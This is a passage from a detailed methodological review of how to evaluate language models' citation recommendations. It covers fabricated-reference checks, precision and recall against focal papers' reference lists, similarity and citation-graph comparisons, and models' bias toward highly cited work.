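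Searching more databases finds more of the real references. Topaz and colleagues searched four and found 548 real works from outside biomedicine through OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research. Cleaning up the references before deciding that they are missing also prevents false alarms. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for 111 million references from papers and preprints in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and 4.9% had no match. Removing web pages, news items and other non-academic sources cut this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again cut it to 1.54%. More than two-thirds of the apparently missing references were therefore false alarms.

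But a wider search can also let invented works through. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found a Google Scholar entry for a 2024 conference paper that does not exist, and a Semantic Scholar entry for a real paper with the last three words of its title missing. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. This rule helps avoid rejecting obscure real works, but it would also accept an invented work if enough authors had copied the reference.

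False alarms also have causes other than gaps in database coverage. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five reference checkers on 71 real references and 33 faulty ones. Each checker wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the real references. The checker with the fewest false alarms searched only three databases, all strongest in computer science and related subjects, while the one with the most searched four, including Crossref and OpenAlex. Misread PDFs and differences in matching rules probably matter at least as much as the number of databases.

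How much these errors distort a result depends on how many of the references are fabricated. Denny and colleagues searched by hand for 464 suspicious references from published papers and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. In the GPT-4o check, 53 of the 58 rejected references were fabricated. Much of this difference arises because researchers rarely cite papers that don't exist, while GPT-4o often did.

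For the same reason, the GPT-4o program would give misleading results for a better model. It missed 5 of the 47 real references in the hand check, or about 11%. If a model invented only 5 references in every 100, the program would correctly reject those 5 and wrongly reject about 10 of the 95 real ones. The measured fabrication rate would be about 15%, three times the true rate. Anyone using this method on newer models would first need to run known real references through the program, including books, foreign-language works and recent preprints, and correct for the share it misses.

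## Scoring recommendations against the paper's own reference list

After checking which recommendations are real, the tester counts how many of them the focal paper cites. If the paper cites T works, the model recommends R references, and M of those are on the paper's list, the scores are:

precision = M / R

recall = M / T

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2M / (R + T)

Suppose a paper on urban foxes cites 20 works. The table gives the scores for three possible requests, assuming a model finds a few more of the 20 works as its own list gets longer.

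| References recommended | On the paper's list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 10% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 40 | 4 | 10% | 20% | 13.3% |

In the middle row, where R and T are both 20, all three scores are equal. They differ slightly if the model returns a few references too many or too few.

Some researchers count only the real recommendations. If 12 of the 20 recommendations in the middle row exist, the 3 that are on the list give a score of 3 out of 12, or 25%. This score can make a model that invents many references look good. A model that made up 19 of its 20 references would score 100% if the remaining one was on the list.

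### GPT-4o's recall

Algaba and colleagues report that 8.78% of GPT-4o's real recommendations were on the focal paper's list. They don't report recall, but it can be calculated from their figures. GPT-4o made 116,939 real recommendations, so about 10,270 of them matched. The true reference lists hold 274,951 references, which puts recall at about 3.7%. Precision across all recommendations, real or not, was also about 3.7%, because GPT-4o returned almost exactly as many references as the researchers requested. For a typical paper with 27 references, GPT-4o named about one of them.

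True recall could be a little higher. The matching program missed an estimated 13,600 real references, and if 8.78% of those were also on the reference lists, recall would be about 4.2%. The increase is probably smaller, because the reference lists also come from SciSciNet and so can't include a work that the program missed because SciSciNet lacks it.

Algaba and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's real recommendations against all 10,000 reference lists at once and found 22.24% of them on at least one. They take this as a sign that researchers do cite much of what GPT-4o recommends. That is surely true, but the percentage depends on how many lists are searched. GPT-4o mostly recommends highly cited works, so searching the lists of all 17.5 million eligible papers would probably turn up nearly all of them.

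### Pooling references and averaging over papers

The 3.7% comes from pooling the references of all 10,000 papers, so a paper with 50 references counts ten times as much as a paper with 5. The alternative is to calculate a score for each paper and average the scores. If a model finds 1 of 50 references for one paper and 2 of 5 for another, the pooled recall is 3 out of 55, or 5.5%, while the average of the two papers' scores (2% and 40%) is 21%.

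The two methods happen to give similar figures for the share of real recommendations on the list, 8.78% when pooled and 9% when averaged over papers. But the median is only 4% and the standard deviation is 13 percentage points, so the results vary widely between papers. A paper can score above zero but no higher than 4% only if it has about 25 or more real recommendations for each match, and the average paper had only about 12. Most papers in the lower half therefore probably had no match at all.

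This kind of average also leaves out the 779 papers for which GPT-4o named no real references, since there is no share to calculate. An average of recall would count each of these papers as zero.

For comparison, Algaba and colleagues shuffled the true references among papers in the same field and counted how many of GPT-4o's real recommendations appeared on the shuffled lists. On average, 0.04% did, compared with 9% for the papers' own lists. GPT-4o's recommendations clearly depended on the particular paper and not just on its field.

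### Scores when the model reads the introduction

In the earlier experiment, where models filled citation gaps in machine learning papers, Algaba and colleagues counted matches in four ways. The figures below are averages over five runs for GPT-4 and three for each other model. The last row covers only gaps where the paper cited a single work.

| Suggestions that match (%) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
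|---|---|---|---|
| Any reference in the paper | 17 | 33 | 41 |
| Any reference in the introduction | 13 | 25 | 33 |
| The reference at that exact gap | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| The reference at that gap, single citations only | 13 | 18 | 28 |

About half of the GPT-4 suggestions that belonged in the introduction were at the right gap. Some of the others may have been in the right group of citations but under the wrong number.

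It would be a mistake to compare GPT-4's 17% with GPT-4o's 3.7% and conclude that GPT-4 knew the literature better. GPT-4o itself matched 33% in the machine learning test. (The two tests used versions of GPT-4o released a few months apart.)

The difference is partly due to the field. Machine learning papers are mostly free to read online, and many cite the same well-known methods and datasets. The other sample is mostly medicine, biology and chemistry.

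The models in the machine learning test also saw a whole introduction and not just an abstract.

The 17% is also less comparable to the GPT-4o figure, because the researchers requested one suggestion for each citation in the introduction but looked for matches in the whole paper, which cites more works. The 13% for the introduction is more comparable in this respect, because the number of suggestions equals the number of citations in the answer key.

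Fabrication explains only part of the difference. Across the five runs, GPT-4 suggested 9,376 real references, of which 2,474 (26%) were in the focal paper's reference list, compared with 8.78% for GPT-4o in the broader test.

### Ten references for a review article

Review articles are another kind of focal paper. *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2025) tested five models on 1,105 reviews published in 2023 in the 51 journals of Annual Reviews, a nonprofit publisher that invites experts to survey their fields. The study first appeared in December 2024, and newer models have since replaced all five.

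The models received a review's title and keywords and had to list the ten most relevant studies, with the authors, journal, year, volume and page numbers of each. In a separate task, they also received the abstract and had to write a review of about 1,000 words with ten citations. The researchers looked up the references in Semantic Scholar and compared them with the published review's reference list.

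| Model | List only: fabricated (%) | List only: on the review's list (%) | With short review: fabricated (%) | With short review: on the review's list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 | 24 | 41 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 20 | 47 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 19 | 49 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88 | 13 | 71 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 95 | 8 |

The columns for fabricated references include real works that the lookup missed. Three people checked 100 of the references by hand, and the program's verdict matched the majority's on 86.

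The bottom row can't be right. About 3% of Llama's references were real, yet 8% were supposedly on the reviews' reference lists, which contain only real works.

The matching rule is the likely cause. Tang and colleagues accepted a reference with the wrong title if at least three of six other details were right: the authors, journal, year, volume, first page and last page. But articles in the same volume of a journal usually share three of these details, the journal, year and volume. The program could therefore count a model's invented article as a match if the review cited a different article from the same volume. This is more likely to happen when the reference list is long.

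GPT-4o's results look odd for the same reason. When it only had to list references, 22% were real and 19% were on the review's list, which would mean the review cited nearly nine in ten of the real ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share is just under half. All the overlap figures in the table are therefore probably too high, and the weaker models' figures may be mostly false matches.

Even without this problem, a model should score better here than in the 10,000-paper experiment. It names only ten works, so it can stick to the best-known ones, and a long review cites many works that could match.

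The names of the scores can also mislead. Tang and colleagues use "precision" for the existence rate, and their "overlap rate" is precision as defined above. In an earlier version, Tang, Duan and Cai (2024) called the overlap rate "recall" and combined it with the existence rate into an F1 of 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a review cites 150 works and 2.4 of the model's ten references are among them, recall is 1.6% and F1 is 3%. The final version dropped both labels.

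Tang and colleagues later gave GPT-5 the same tasks for 651 reviews published in 2025 and found that it still fabricated a substantial share of its references.

### Does low overlap rule out memorized lists?

The low overlap rules out wholesale copying of reference lists, but it can't establish the other conclusion Algaba and colleagues draw from it, that GPT-4o's recommendations come from broad pattern matching and not from simple recall.

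Average recall can conceal a small number of memorized reference lists. If GPT-4o had reproduced the complete lists of 100 papers, they would account for about 2,750 matches, more than a quarter of the total, and overall recall could still be 3.7%.

Another problem is that the researchers asked for relevant references rather than the paper's own list, so GPT-4o might have recommended other works even when it could have recited the list.

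Algaba and colleagues make a similar argument about the machine learning papers, taking GPT-4's few exact matches as evidence that it had not memorized the references. But those papers came out after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, so their dates already rule out memorized lists. The result is more useful as a measure of how often a model can match a list it hasn't seen, which was 13% of suggestions for the introduction. GPT-4o could also have reached its 3.7% without memorized lists, but the two tests differ in field and in how much context the model had, so we can't use the 13% to estimate how many matches to expect from GPT-4o.

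It would be more informative to ask a model directly for a paper's reference list, or to supply the first ten references and see whether it continues in the printed order. Matches on obscure works would also be stronger evidence than matches on famous ones, which a model could name from general knowledge of the field. In the machine learning test, the suggestions that appeared in the focal paper were mostly at gaps where the true reference was very highly cited, which points towards general knowledge.

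Repeating the request helps less. *GhostCite* sent models the same request several times and found that real references recurred more consistently than fabricated ones. But the real references the models produced most often were famous works, so a recurring reference may just be famous.

### What a reference list leaves out

Low recall can also come from the answer key, because authors cite only a small selection of the relevant literature.

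Suppose 500 papers are relevant to a topic and the authors cite 27 of them. A model that picked 27 of the 500 at random would match, on average, 27 × 27 / 500, or about 1.5 references. Its recall would be 5.4%, even though every recommendation was relevant. With 200 relevant papers, recall would be 13.5%. Authors don't choose at random, so two specialists would probably agree more often than this, but Algaba and colleagues did not measure how often. Giving specialists the same abstracts and asking them for the same number of references would provide a human score to compare with GPT-4o's.

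Some references are also much harder to predict than others. An abstract may be enough to predict the main rival method, but it rarely indicates which paper the authors will cite for a definition. Recall gives both the same weight. Liu and colleagues had models label each citation they restored as supporting the paper's work, contrasting with it, or merely mentioning something such as background or a definition. Reporting recall separately for each of these types would show whether a model misses the central works or the incidental ones.

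Timing has a smaller effect. Mobini and colleagues found that 6% of GPT-4o's real suggestions, roughly 7,000, were newer than the focal paper. Removing them would raise the share on the paper's reference list from 8.78% to about 9.3%. Recall would not change, because its denominator is the number of works the paper cites.

The answer key may also be incomplete, since a database can link a reference only to a work it has a record of. If SciSciNet failed to link one of a paper's references, a model that named that work would get no credit.

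Reference lists are at least partly predictable, however. *Academic Literature Recommendation in Large-scale Citation Networks Enhanced by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that works from a network of citations instead of a model's memory. Its top 20 recommendations included 76% of an article's references on average, and its first recommendation was correct 85% of the time. The 76% is partly due to articles with very few references in the dataset. An article with only two, for example, scores 100% if both are among the 20 recommendations.

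### Comparing a model with a list of famous papers

The random lists that Algaba and colleagues used are easy to beat, because most published papers are obscure and a random reference from medicine probably has nothing to do with the disease the focal paper studies. A harder comparison is a program that recommends the same most-cited works for every paper in a field. If it did as well as GPT-4o, GPT-4o's recall would not be evidence that the model could match references to a particular paper.

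To estimate how such a program would do, suppose every paper in a field cites 27 works and the program always recommends the same 27. Its average recall is then the average share of the field's papers that cite each recommended work. If 1% of papers cite each one, recall is 1%. To equal GPT-4o's 3.7%, the program would need to recommend works that appear, on average, on 3.7% of the field's reference lists.

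Hardly any work is cited that widely in a field as broad as medicine, so GPT-4o would almost certainly do better. Its answers also varied too much to come from a fixed list for each field, since only 28.7% of its real recommendations came up for more than one focal paper.

The comparison would be much closer within a narrow topic, where a third of papers might cite the same standard method. Models seem to rely on papers that introduced such methods. The real references they gave most often in *GhostCite* included the papers that introduced NeRF, a way of building 3D scenes from photographs, and U-Net, a network for outlining objects in medical images. GPT-4o could have reached 3.7% by identifying each paper's topic and naming the topic's best-known works. This takes some knowledge of the literature, but less than a specialist uses to choose references for a particular argument.

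A baseline for narrow topics could use embeddings to find the 100 earlier papers closest to the focal paper, then recommend the works those papers cite most often. A model that beat this baseline would show knowledge of something more specific than which works are famous in the topic.

Neither Algaba and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues report a most-cited baseline of either kind. Mobini and colleagues added two stricter comparisons to the GPT-4o data. One drew references at random from the same subfield (out of 292), and the other drew them at random from papers no newer than the focal paper.

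*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) limits the influence of fame in another way. Its benchmark starts with 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training one model on another's outputs. Each had between 50 and 500 citations, which excludes obscure papers and classics. Each prompt offered the model 30 randomly chosen papers, with identifying details hidden, and let it cite up to ten. The baseline was again random, picking the same number of papers from the same 30. This test can show which papers a model prefers from a given list, but not how much of its unaided recall comes from naming famous works.

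Checking this for GPT-4o would require no new queries to the model, because its recommendations are public and SciSciNet has the citation counts and reference lists needed to build the baseline.

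## Judging recommendations that the paper did not cite

About 91% of GPT-4o's real recommendations, roughly 106,700, were missing from the focal paper's reference list. Some are probably good suggestions that the authors had no room for or didn't know about, and others are probably irrelevant. Recall counts them all as misses. Researchers have tried to separate the good suggestions from the irrelevant ones by comparing their text with the focal paper, looking at how the recommended papers cite one another, and asking people.

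A cruder check is whether any other paper cites the recommended work. Algaba and colleagues found 22.24% of the recommendations on at least one true reference list. Excluding those on the focal paper's own list leaves about 15,700 that only other papers in the sample cite. But a famous trial of breast cancer screening would probably pass this check even if GPT-4o had recommended it for the hedgehog paper. It would be more informative to count only citations from papers that share several references with the focal paper.

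### Comparing the text

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent texts) point in the same direction. For lists a and b, it is:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, with two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

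Algaba and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model to compare the title and abstract of each focal paper with the title of each reference. GPT-4o's recommendations were about as close to the focal paper as that paper's actual references were, and far closer than the references of a random paper in the same field. They found the same pattern with SPECTER2, an embedding model designed for scientific text.

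However, the fabricated references scored slightly higher on similarity than the real ones. Algaba and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o fitted these titles too closely to the abstract it had been given. For the hedgehog paper, it might invent "Effects of street lighting on the foraging behaviour of urban hedgehogs", which is closer to the abstract than most real papers could be. A program with no knowledge of the literature could get a high score by rewording the abstract into 31 titles. Similarity is therefore useful only for references that have passed the existence check.

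Even among real works, it undervalues those cited for reasons other than their subject. The hedgehog paper might need a reference for the statistics of radio tracking, whose title might not mention hedgehogs, lighting or cities.

Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, show how large this effect can be. They had a language model grade references from 0 to 5 for relevance by comparing the full text of the citing paper with each reference's title and abstract. The model graded the reference lists of 250 computer science papers and equally long lists from several search systems. Only 51.4% of the papers' own references scored 3 or higher, compared with 86.0% and 87.8% for the two best systems.

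The results probably don't mean that the systems chose better references than the authors did. Computer scientists routinely cite the paper behind a standard training algorithm or a piece of software, even though its abstract may have nothing to do with their topic. Sahu and colleagues accept this as a good reason to cite a paper, but they think it's harder to defend when such citations make up nearly half the list. The comparison also favours the systems because they ranked papers using the same texts that the grader saw. Nobody has yet checked the grades against human grades.

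Sahu and colleagues also think self-citation explains part of the gap, because authors cited their own or their co-authors' work about 2.5 times as often as the best systems did. But the paper's figures suggest otherwise, since these references averaged 56.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 51.2 for all the authors' references. Removing them would make the authors' score slightly worse.

The researchers interviewed for *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025) similarly complained that language models often treat every overlap in topic as equally important. The researchers looked for work with a similar rationale, method or research question, and considered who wrote it and where it appeared. Cosine similarity to an abstract can't distinguish between these reasons for choosing a paper.

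### Links between the recommended papers

Another approach is to check whether the recommended papers cite each other, without using the text. The references in a real paper usually do, because they belong to the same line of research.

Mobini and colleagues built three citation graphs for each focal paper. One contained its true references, one contained the real papers GPT-4o recommended, and one contained the field-matched random baseline of shuffled true references. They randomly removed references from the true and shuffled lists until all three graphs were the same size, and they ignored which paper cited which.

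Every graph links the focal paper to each reference on its list, even if the paper doesn't cite it. All three graphs therefore start as a star centered on the focal paper, and only the links between references can differ.

Suppose a list has five references, A to E. A and C both cite B, and D cites E. Together with the focal paper's five links, the graph has six papers and eight links. Mobini and colleagues described such graphs with the total number of links and four other measures:

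- Degree centrality is the share of the other papers that a paper has links to. B has links to A, C and the focal paper, so its score is 3 out of 5, or 0.6.
- Closeness centrality is the number of other papers divided by the total number of steps needed to reach them. B needs one step to reach three papers and two steps to reach the other two, so its score is 5/7, or 0.71.
- The clustering coefficient is the share of a paper's neighbours that also have links to each other. The focal paper's five neighbours form ten pairs, three of which have a link, so its score is 0.3.
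- Eigenvector centrality gives a paper a high score if its neighbours also have high scores.

They averaged and summarized these measures over each graph, then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify where a graph came from. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also trained four types of graph neural network, which repeatedly combine each paper's numbers with those of its neighbours before classifying the whole graph. They repeated both experiments with embeddings of the titles instead of the link measures, then repeated everything with lists from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

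| Classifier and input | GPT-4o or true list? | Claude or true list? | GPT-4o or shuffled list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, links | 60.8% | 53.9% | 92.8% |
| Graph neural networks, links | 51.7–57.7% | 50.1–50.4% | 88.5% |
| Random forest, titles | 83.5% | 76.9% | 95.3% |
| Graph neural networks, titles | 93.1–93.8% | 94.2–94.6% | 95.2–97.4% |

The random forest could easily tell GPT-4o's lists from shuffled ones using links alone, but it was only 60.8% accurate at telling them from human lists. Mobini and colleagues describe this as near chance. The accuracy is low, but guessing would rarely score more than two points away from 50% on a test set of about 2,800 graphs, so GPT-4o's lists do differ slightly in structure from human ones.

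Short lists could make the graphs look too similar. If GPT-4o named only one real work, all three graphs consist of two papers and one link, and no classifier could separate them. The Claude results suggest that this isn't the main reason the model's graphs resemble the true ones. Claude had far fewer papers with no real recommendations, so its graphs were probably larger. The forest then got better at separating true lists from shuffled ones (96.0%, up from 89.6%) but worse at separating true lists from the model's. Claude may also have named more of the true references, which would itself make its graphs more like the true ones.

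### Could famous papers produce the same graphs?

GPT-4o tends to recommend heavily cited papers, and Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in six other models, including GPT-5.1. This tendency alone might produce a realistic citation graph. If a third of the papers on a topic cite the same standard method, then in a list that includes that method, about a third of the later papers will cite it, whoever chose them.

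The shuffled lists can't rule this out. Shuffling preserves the citation counts of the works that human authors chose, and GPT-4o's choices have higher counts. The shuffled references also come from a whole field, such as medicine, so they would rarely cite each other anyway. Mobini and colleagues got similar results when they shuffled within 292 subfields, but SciSciNet averages more than 450,000 papers per subfield, so two references from the same subfield may still have little in common.

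Algaba and colleagues found some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. They looked for links between GPT-4o's recommendations and the focal paper's true references. For the average paper, 9% of the real recommendations were on the true list, another 54% had a link to some other reference, and 37% had no links. Most of the 54% had a direct link to at least one true reference. When they swapped in shuffled references from the same field, 49% of the recommendations still had a link, but mostly to each other.

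So GPT-4o wasn't just naming the most famous papers in each field, since those would have linked about as well to the shuffled references. But it could have been naming the most famous papers on each topic. The best-known papers on urban mammals would have many links to the hedgehog paper's true references, and a model could list them even if it couldn't pick out the ones that mattered to a study of street lighting.

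To test this, researchers could build graphs from the narrow-topic baseline, which consists of the works that the most similar papers cite most often. If these graphs also resembled human ones, a realistic structure would only show that a model had identified the topic and knew its standard works. Otherwise, GPT-4o's graphs would be better evidence of something more specific.

### What the titles give away

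With embeddings of the titles, the random forest identified GPT-4o's lists 83.5% of the time, and the graph neural networks about 93% of the time. This is compatible with the finding that recommendations and true references are equally close to the focal paper, because cosine similarity reduces 3,072 numbers to one. Two titles can be equally far from an abstract in different directions, and a classifier that uses all the numbers can learn the direction in which GPT-4o's recommendations tend to lie.

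When Mobini and colleagues replaced the embeddings with random numbers, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the forest relies on what the embeddings represent and not just on how many numbers they contain. Accuracy also depends on the embedding model, and was only 75.0% with SPECTER2.

They leave open which features of the titles the classifiers used. GPT-4o tends to choose works with shorter titles, so some of the difference could be style. The classifiers may also have learned to recognize GPT-4o's favourite papers. Since 28.70% of its real recommendations came up for more than one focal paper, the same work could appear in both the training graphs and the test graphs. Removing these repeated works from the test graphs would show how much they help. (Human authors also cite the same works as each other, so we would need the equivalent figure for the true lists to know whether 28.70% is high.)

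Mobini and colleagues also trained classifiers on GPT-4o's lists and tested them on Claude's. The random forest was right 72.1% of the time, not far below the 76.9% it reached when trained on Claude's own lists, so the two models' choices differ from human choices in some of the same ways. The graph neural networks' accuracy fell much further, from about 94% to between 68% and 80%, so much of their extra accuracy probably came from patterns specific to one model.

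High classifier accuracy shows that the models choose references differently, but it doesn't show that their recommendations are worse. A specialist who preferred older papers or a particular school of thought might also produce lists that a classifier could recognize, so someone still has to judge whether the recommendations are good.

### Asking people

Byun, Vasicek and Seppi (2024) collected human judgements in *This Reference Does Not Exist*. They defined three citation recommendation tasks and annotated the references that several models suggested. The papers came from two very different computer science conferences, CHI, which covers how people use computers, and EMNLP, which covers language processing. GPT-4 was much better than earlier models at giving correct titles and authors, but its suggestions may not have been more relevant. All the models appeared to do better on EMNLP papers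 than on CHI papers.

This result makes sense if relevant references are easy to recommend. Walters and Wilder found that even ChatGPT's fabricated references were at least broadly relevant, so a better model has little room to improve on relevance. A stricter test, such as whether this particular paper should cite the work, might still separate the models.

Choi and colleagues applied a stricter test to single sentences, having two or more experts judge whether each alternative citation supported the claim at least as well as the original. The table shows how often a system's first suggestion was the original citation, and how often it was a citation the experts accepted. The results show how much a system's score depends on which citations count as correct, but they don't measure what a model remembers, because all the systems could search.

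| System | Original citation | Accepted citation |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' system with DeepSeek-R1 | 68.1% | 71.6% |
| The same with Kimi-K2 | 59.7% | 71.6% |
| The same with Qwen3 | 53.1% | 66.0% |
| The same with GPT-4o | 45.1% | 62.9% |
| The same with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.2% | 48.4% |
| Earlier system from Press and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 35.4% | 50.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 is eight points ahead of Kimi-K2 if only the original citation counts, but the two are level if accepted alternatives count too. With five suggestions each, Kimi-K2 leads by 87.8% to 82.6%. Scoring against the original citations can therefore change which model looks best. The two sets of scores may not cover exactly the same sentences, because the experts judged a sample.

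The experts agreed with each other 72.7% of the time. Choi and colleagues call this high, but two people who each accepted half the suggestions at random would agree 50% of the time. The experts were also judging citations for single sentences, where a citation either supports a specific claim or doesn't. They might well agree less about which works a whole paper should cite.

Human judgement can also improve the answer key by giving more weight to the references that matter most. Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026), in *From Citations to Contributions*, used language models to estimate how much each cited work contributes to a paper, and checked the estimates against experts' annotations of 50 papers. Simple measures such as citation frequency were not enough to estimate this. If the answer key weighted references by contribution, a model would score higher for naming a work the paper builds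 on than one it mentions in passing.

A simpler option is to have people sort the true references by importance. For *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), 11 doctoral students each chose a paper they felt comfortable judging. Each named at least six references that a good related work section should include and at least six that it could omit or replace. Recall could then count only the important references, so missing a replaceable one wouldn't lower a model's score. Since the instructions required at least six of each, the labels don't show what share of a typical list is replaceable.

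Peer reviewers also name relevant papers that a submission failed to cite. *Recommending Missed Citations Identified by Reviewers* (2024) collects these requests from reviews at leading conferences. If a model recommends one of the requested papers, its recommendation matches a reviewer's judgement. But reviewers usually mention only a few missing papers, so a recommendation they didn't mention could still be good. Some reviewers also request citations to their own work.

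Specialists could judge GPT-4o's uncited recommendations directly without an enormous effort. A random sample of 400 of the 106,700 would be enough to estimate the share they consider suitable to within about five percentage points. The sample should be mixed with some of the true references and some well-known papers on the same topic, and the specialists should rate them all. If they rated GPT-4o's recommendations no higher than the well-known papers, this would be evidence that the model knows the topic's standard works, but not that it can choose among them.

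## Which papers and authors the models favour

Algaba and colleagues found that about 90% of the real works GPT-4o recommended were in the top 10% by citations for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%. The papers' original references reached the top 1% less than half as often. The ranking compares each work only with others from the same field and year, so GPT-4o couldn't have got this result just by naming older works or works from heavily cited fields.

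Language models tend to recommend papers with more citations than the ones the authors chose, which researchers call citation bias. This bias could strengthen the Matthew effect, in which highly cited papers gain still more citations. The sociologist Robert Merton described the effect in 1968 and named it after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have much.

### Other explanations for the citation gap

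GPT-4o's real recommendations might just correspond to the best-known works in the authors' reference list. The comparison with shortened reference lists tests this. If GPT-4o named 13 real works for the hedgehog paper, they would be compared with the 13 most cited of the paper's 31 references.

This is a hard test because it compares all of GPT-4o's real recommendations with only the most famous of the authors' choices. For each focal paper, the researchers took the median citation count of each list, then tested whether the differences across a field were consistently in one direction. GPT-4o's recommendations still had significantly more citations in 14 of the 19 fields. The exceptions were history, philosophy, geography, geology and medicine.

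Philosophy has only 15 focal papers, so the test could easily miss a real difference there. But medicine is one of the largest fields in the sample, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the result there. GPT-4o's recommendations in medicine may have been about as famous as the best-known works the authors cited.

Books explain little of the gap. They tend to get more citations than articles, and GPT-4o recommended slightly more of them than the authors cited. But even the journal articles it recommended had about as many citations as the books on the true reference lists.

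Algaba and colleagues had already found a large gap in their machine learning test, where the real papers GPT-4 suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the authors' references. The authors' references were newer on average and had had less time to collect citations, so the researchers compared the two groups within six publication periods. GPT-4's suggestions had more citations in every period. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for title length, number of authors and venue, and appeared again with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

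Hindsight could explain part of the gap in the 10,000-paper experiment, because the citation counts include every citation a work has received since publication. Suppose two papers on urban mammals came out in 2011, and only one later became famous. When the hedgehog paper came out in 2013, nobody could have known which it would be, but GPT-4o trained on text from the following decade. Counting only the citations each work had when the focal paper appeared would remove this advantage. Hindsight can't explain the machine learning result, however, because GPT-4's training data ended before the focal papers came out.

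Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4 (a Chinese model) for 50 papers in each of four areas of artificial intelligence, and the recommendations had fewer citations on average than a comparison list. But the researchers built that list by sorting papers by citation count and screening them by hand, so the recommendations could hardly have had a higher average. The researchers also treated any recommendation with fewer than 100 citations as false, so the results can't show how often the models named obscure works.

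### Titles, teams, journals and dates

GPT-4o's recommendations had shorter titles than the authors' references, and the recommendations that really exist had the shortest. They also had fewer authors, mostly one to three, compared with two to six for the authors' references. Algaba and colleagues point out that short titles and author lists are easier to learn and reproduce correctly. The existence check may exaggerate both preferences, because a model has more chances to make an error in a long title or list of names, and such an error can stop the reference from matching.

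The models' preference for papers by small teams, unlike their preference for famous papers, doesn't follow human citation habits. Earlier research found that papers with more authors tend to attract more citations.

GPT-4o also favoured prestigious journals. *Nature* and *Science* rank near the top for both GPT-4o and the authors, but *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* are in the top ten only for GPT-4o's real recommendations. *PLOS ONE* and *Applied Physics Letters*, which publish large numbers of papers, are in the top ten only for the authors' references.

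GPT-4o's lower rate of self-citation, which made its lists less biased than the authors' own in one respect, held in every field.

GPT-4o's recommendations were more recent overall than the authors' references, mainly because the ones it fabricated had recent dates. Its real recommendations had the same median publication year as the authors' references, but they included fewer works from before 2000, more from 2000 to 2012, and fewer from the latest years. In the machine learning test, GPT-4's real suggestions were older than the authors' references.

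### Supporting and critical citations

Liu and colleagues had their models write a sentence for each gap as well as name the works it cites. This let them examine why an author would cite each work, which a list of references alone doesn't show. Besides GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, they tested Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5 72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemini 3 Flash then classified each original or replacement sentence by whether it used the cited work to support its own paper's argument, contrasted the work with that argument, or only mentioned the work. It didn't have the titles of the cited works.

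One paper discusses whether language models have theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. Its authors cited a study to argue that models fail to use this ability when making decisions. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a sentence saying that the ability can emerge in language models, and cited a different paper.

When the authors' sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases. Overall, 19% of the authors' sentences were contrasting, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' sentences. Five of the six models also wrote more supporting sentences than the authors did. For GPT-5.1, 41% of sentences were supporting, compared with 21% for the authors.

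The settings may account for some of the missing criticism. Liu and colleagues set the models to choose the most likely wording at each step, which can make uncommon kinds of sentence even rarer. But most of the original sentences merely mentioned a work, so this should have produced more neutral sentences, and instead the number of supporting ones doubled. The judge doesn't seem to have caused that increase either, because when three people labelled 77 pairs of original and GPT-5.1 sentences, the supporting share by majority vote also rose, from 37% to 55%. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed how often it wrote contrasting sentences.

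The citation bias also depended on the type of sentence. In supporting sentences, DeepSeek-V3.2 cited works with about 4.5 times as many citations as the authors' choices, and GPT-5.1 cited works with about 3.6 times as many. The gap was much smaller in contrasting sentences, where Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 72B actually cited less famous works than the authors did. (The paper's abstract says that contrasting citations amplify the preference for popular and older papers, but the detailed results show this only for older ones.)

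The preference for older work probably does more harm in sentences that contrast a paper with competing work, which is often new. The works that authors cited in these sentences were 2.25 years old on average, compared with 3.07 years for works they only mentioned. A model that recommends an older competing work may leave out the method that the paper most needs to improve on.

Liu and colleagues also measured the social distance between citing and cited authors. They built a network of 2.1 million researchers, linking any two who had published together between 2015 and 2024. A self-citation has a distance of 0, a co-author's work 1, and the work of a co-author's co-author 2. The average was 3.40 for the authors' citations and between 3.65 and 3.89 for the models'. Work by the citing authors or their co-authors made up 7% to 10% of the authors' citations, compared with 0.5% to 1.6% of the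 models'.

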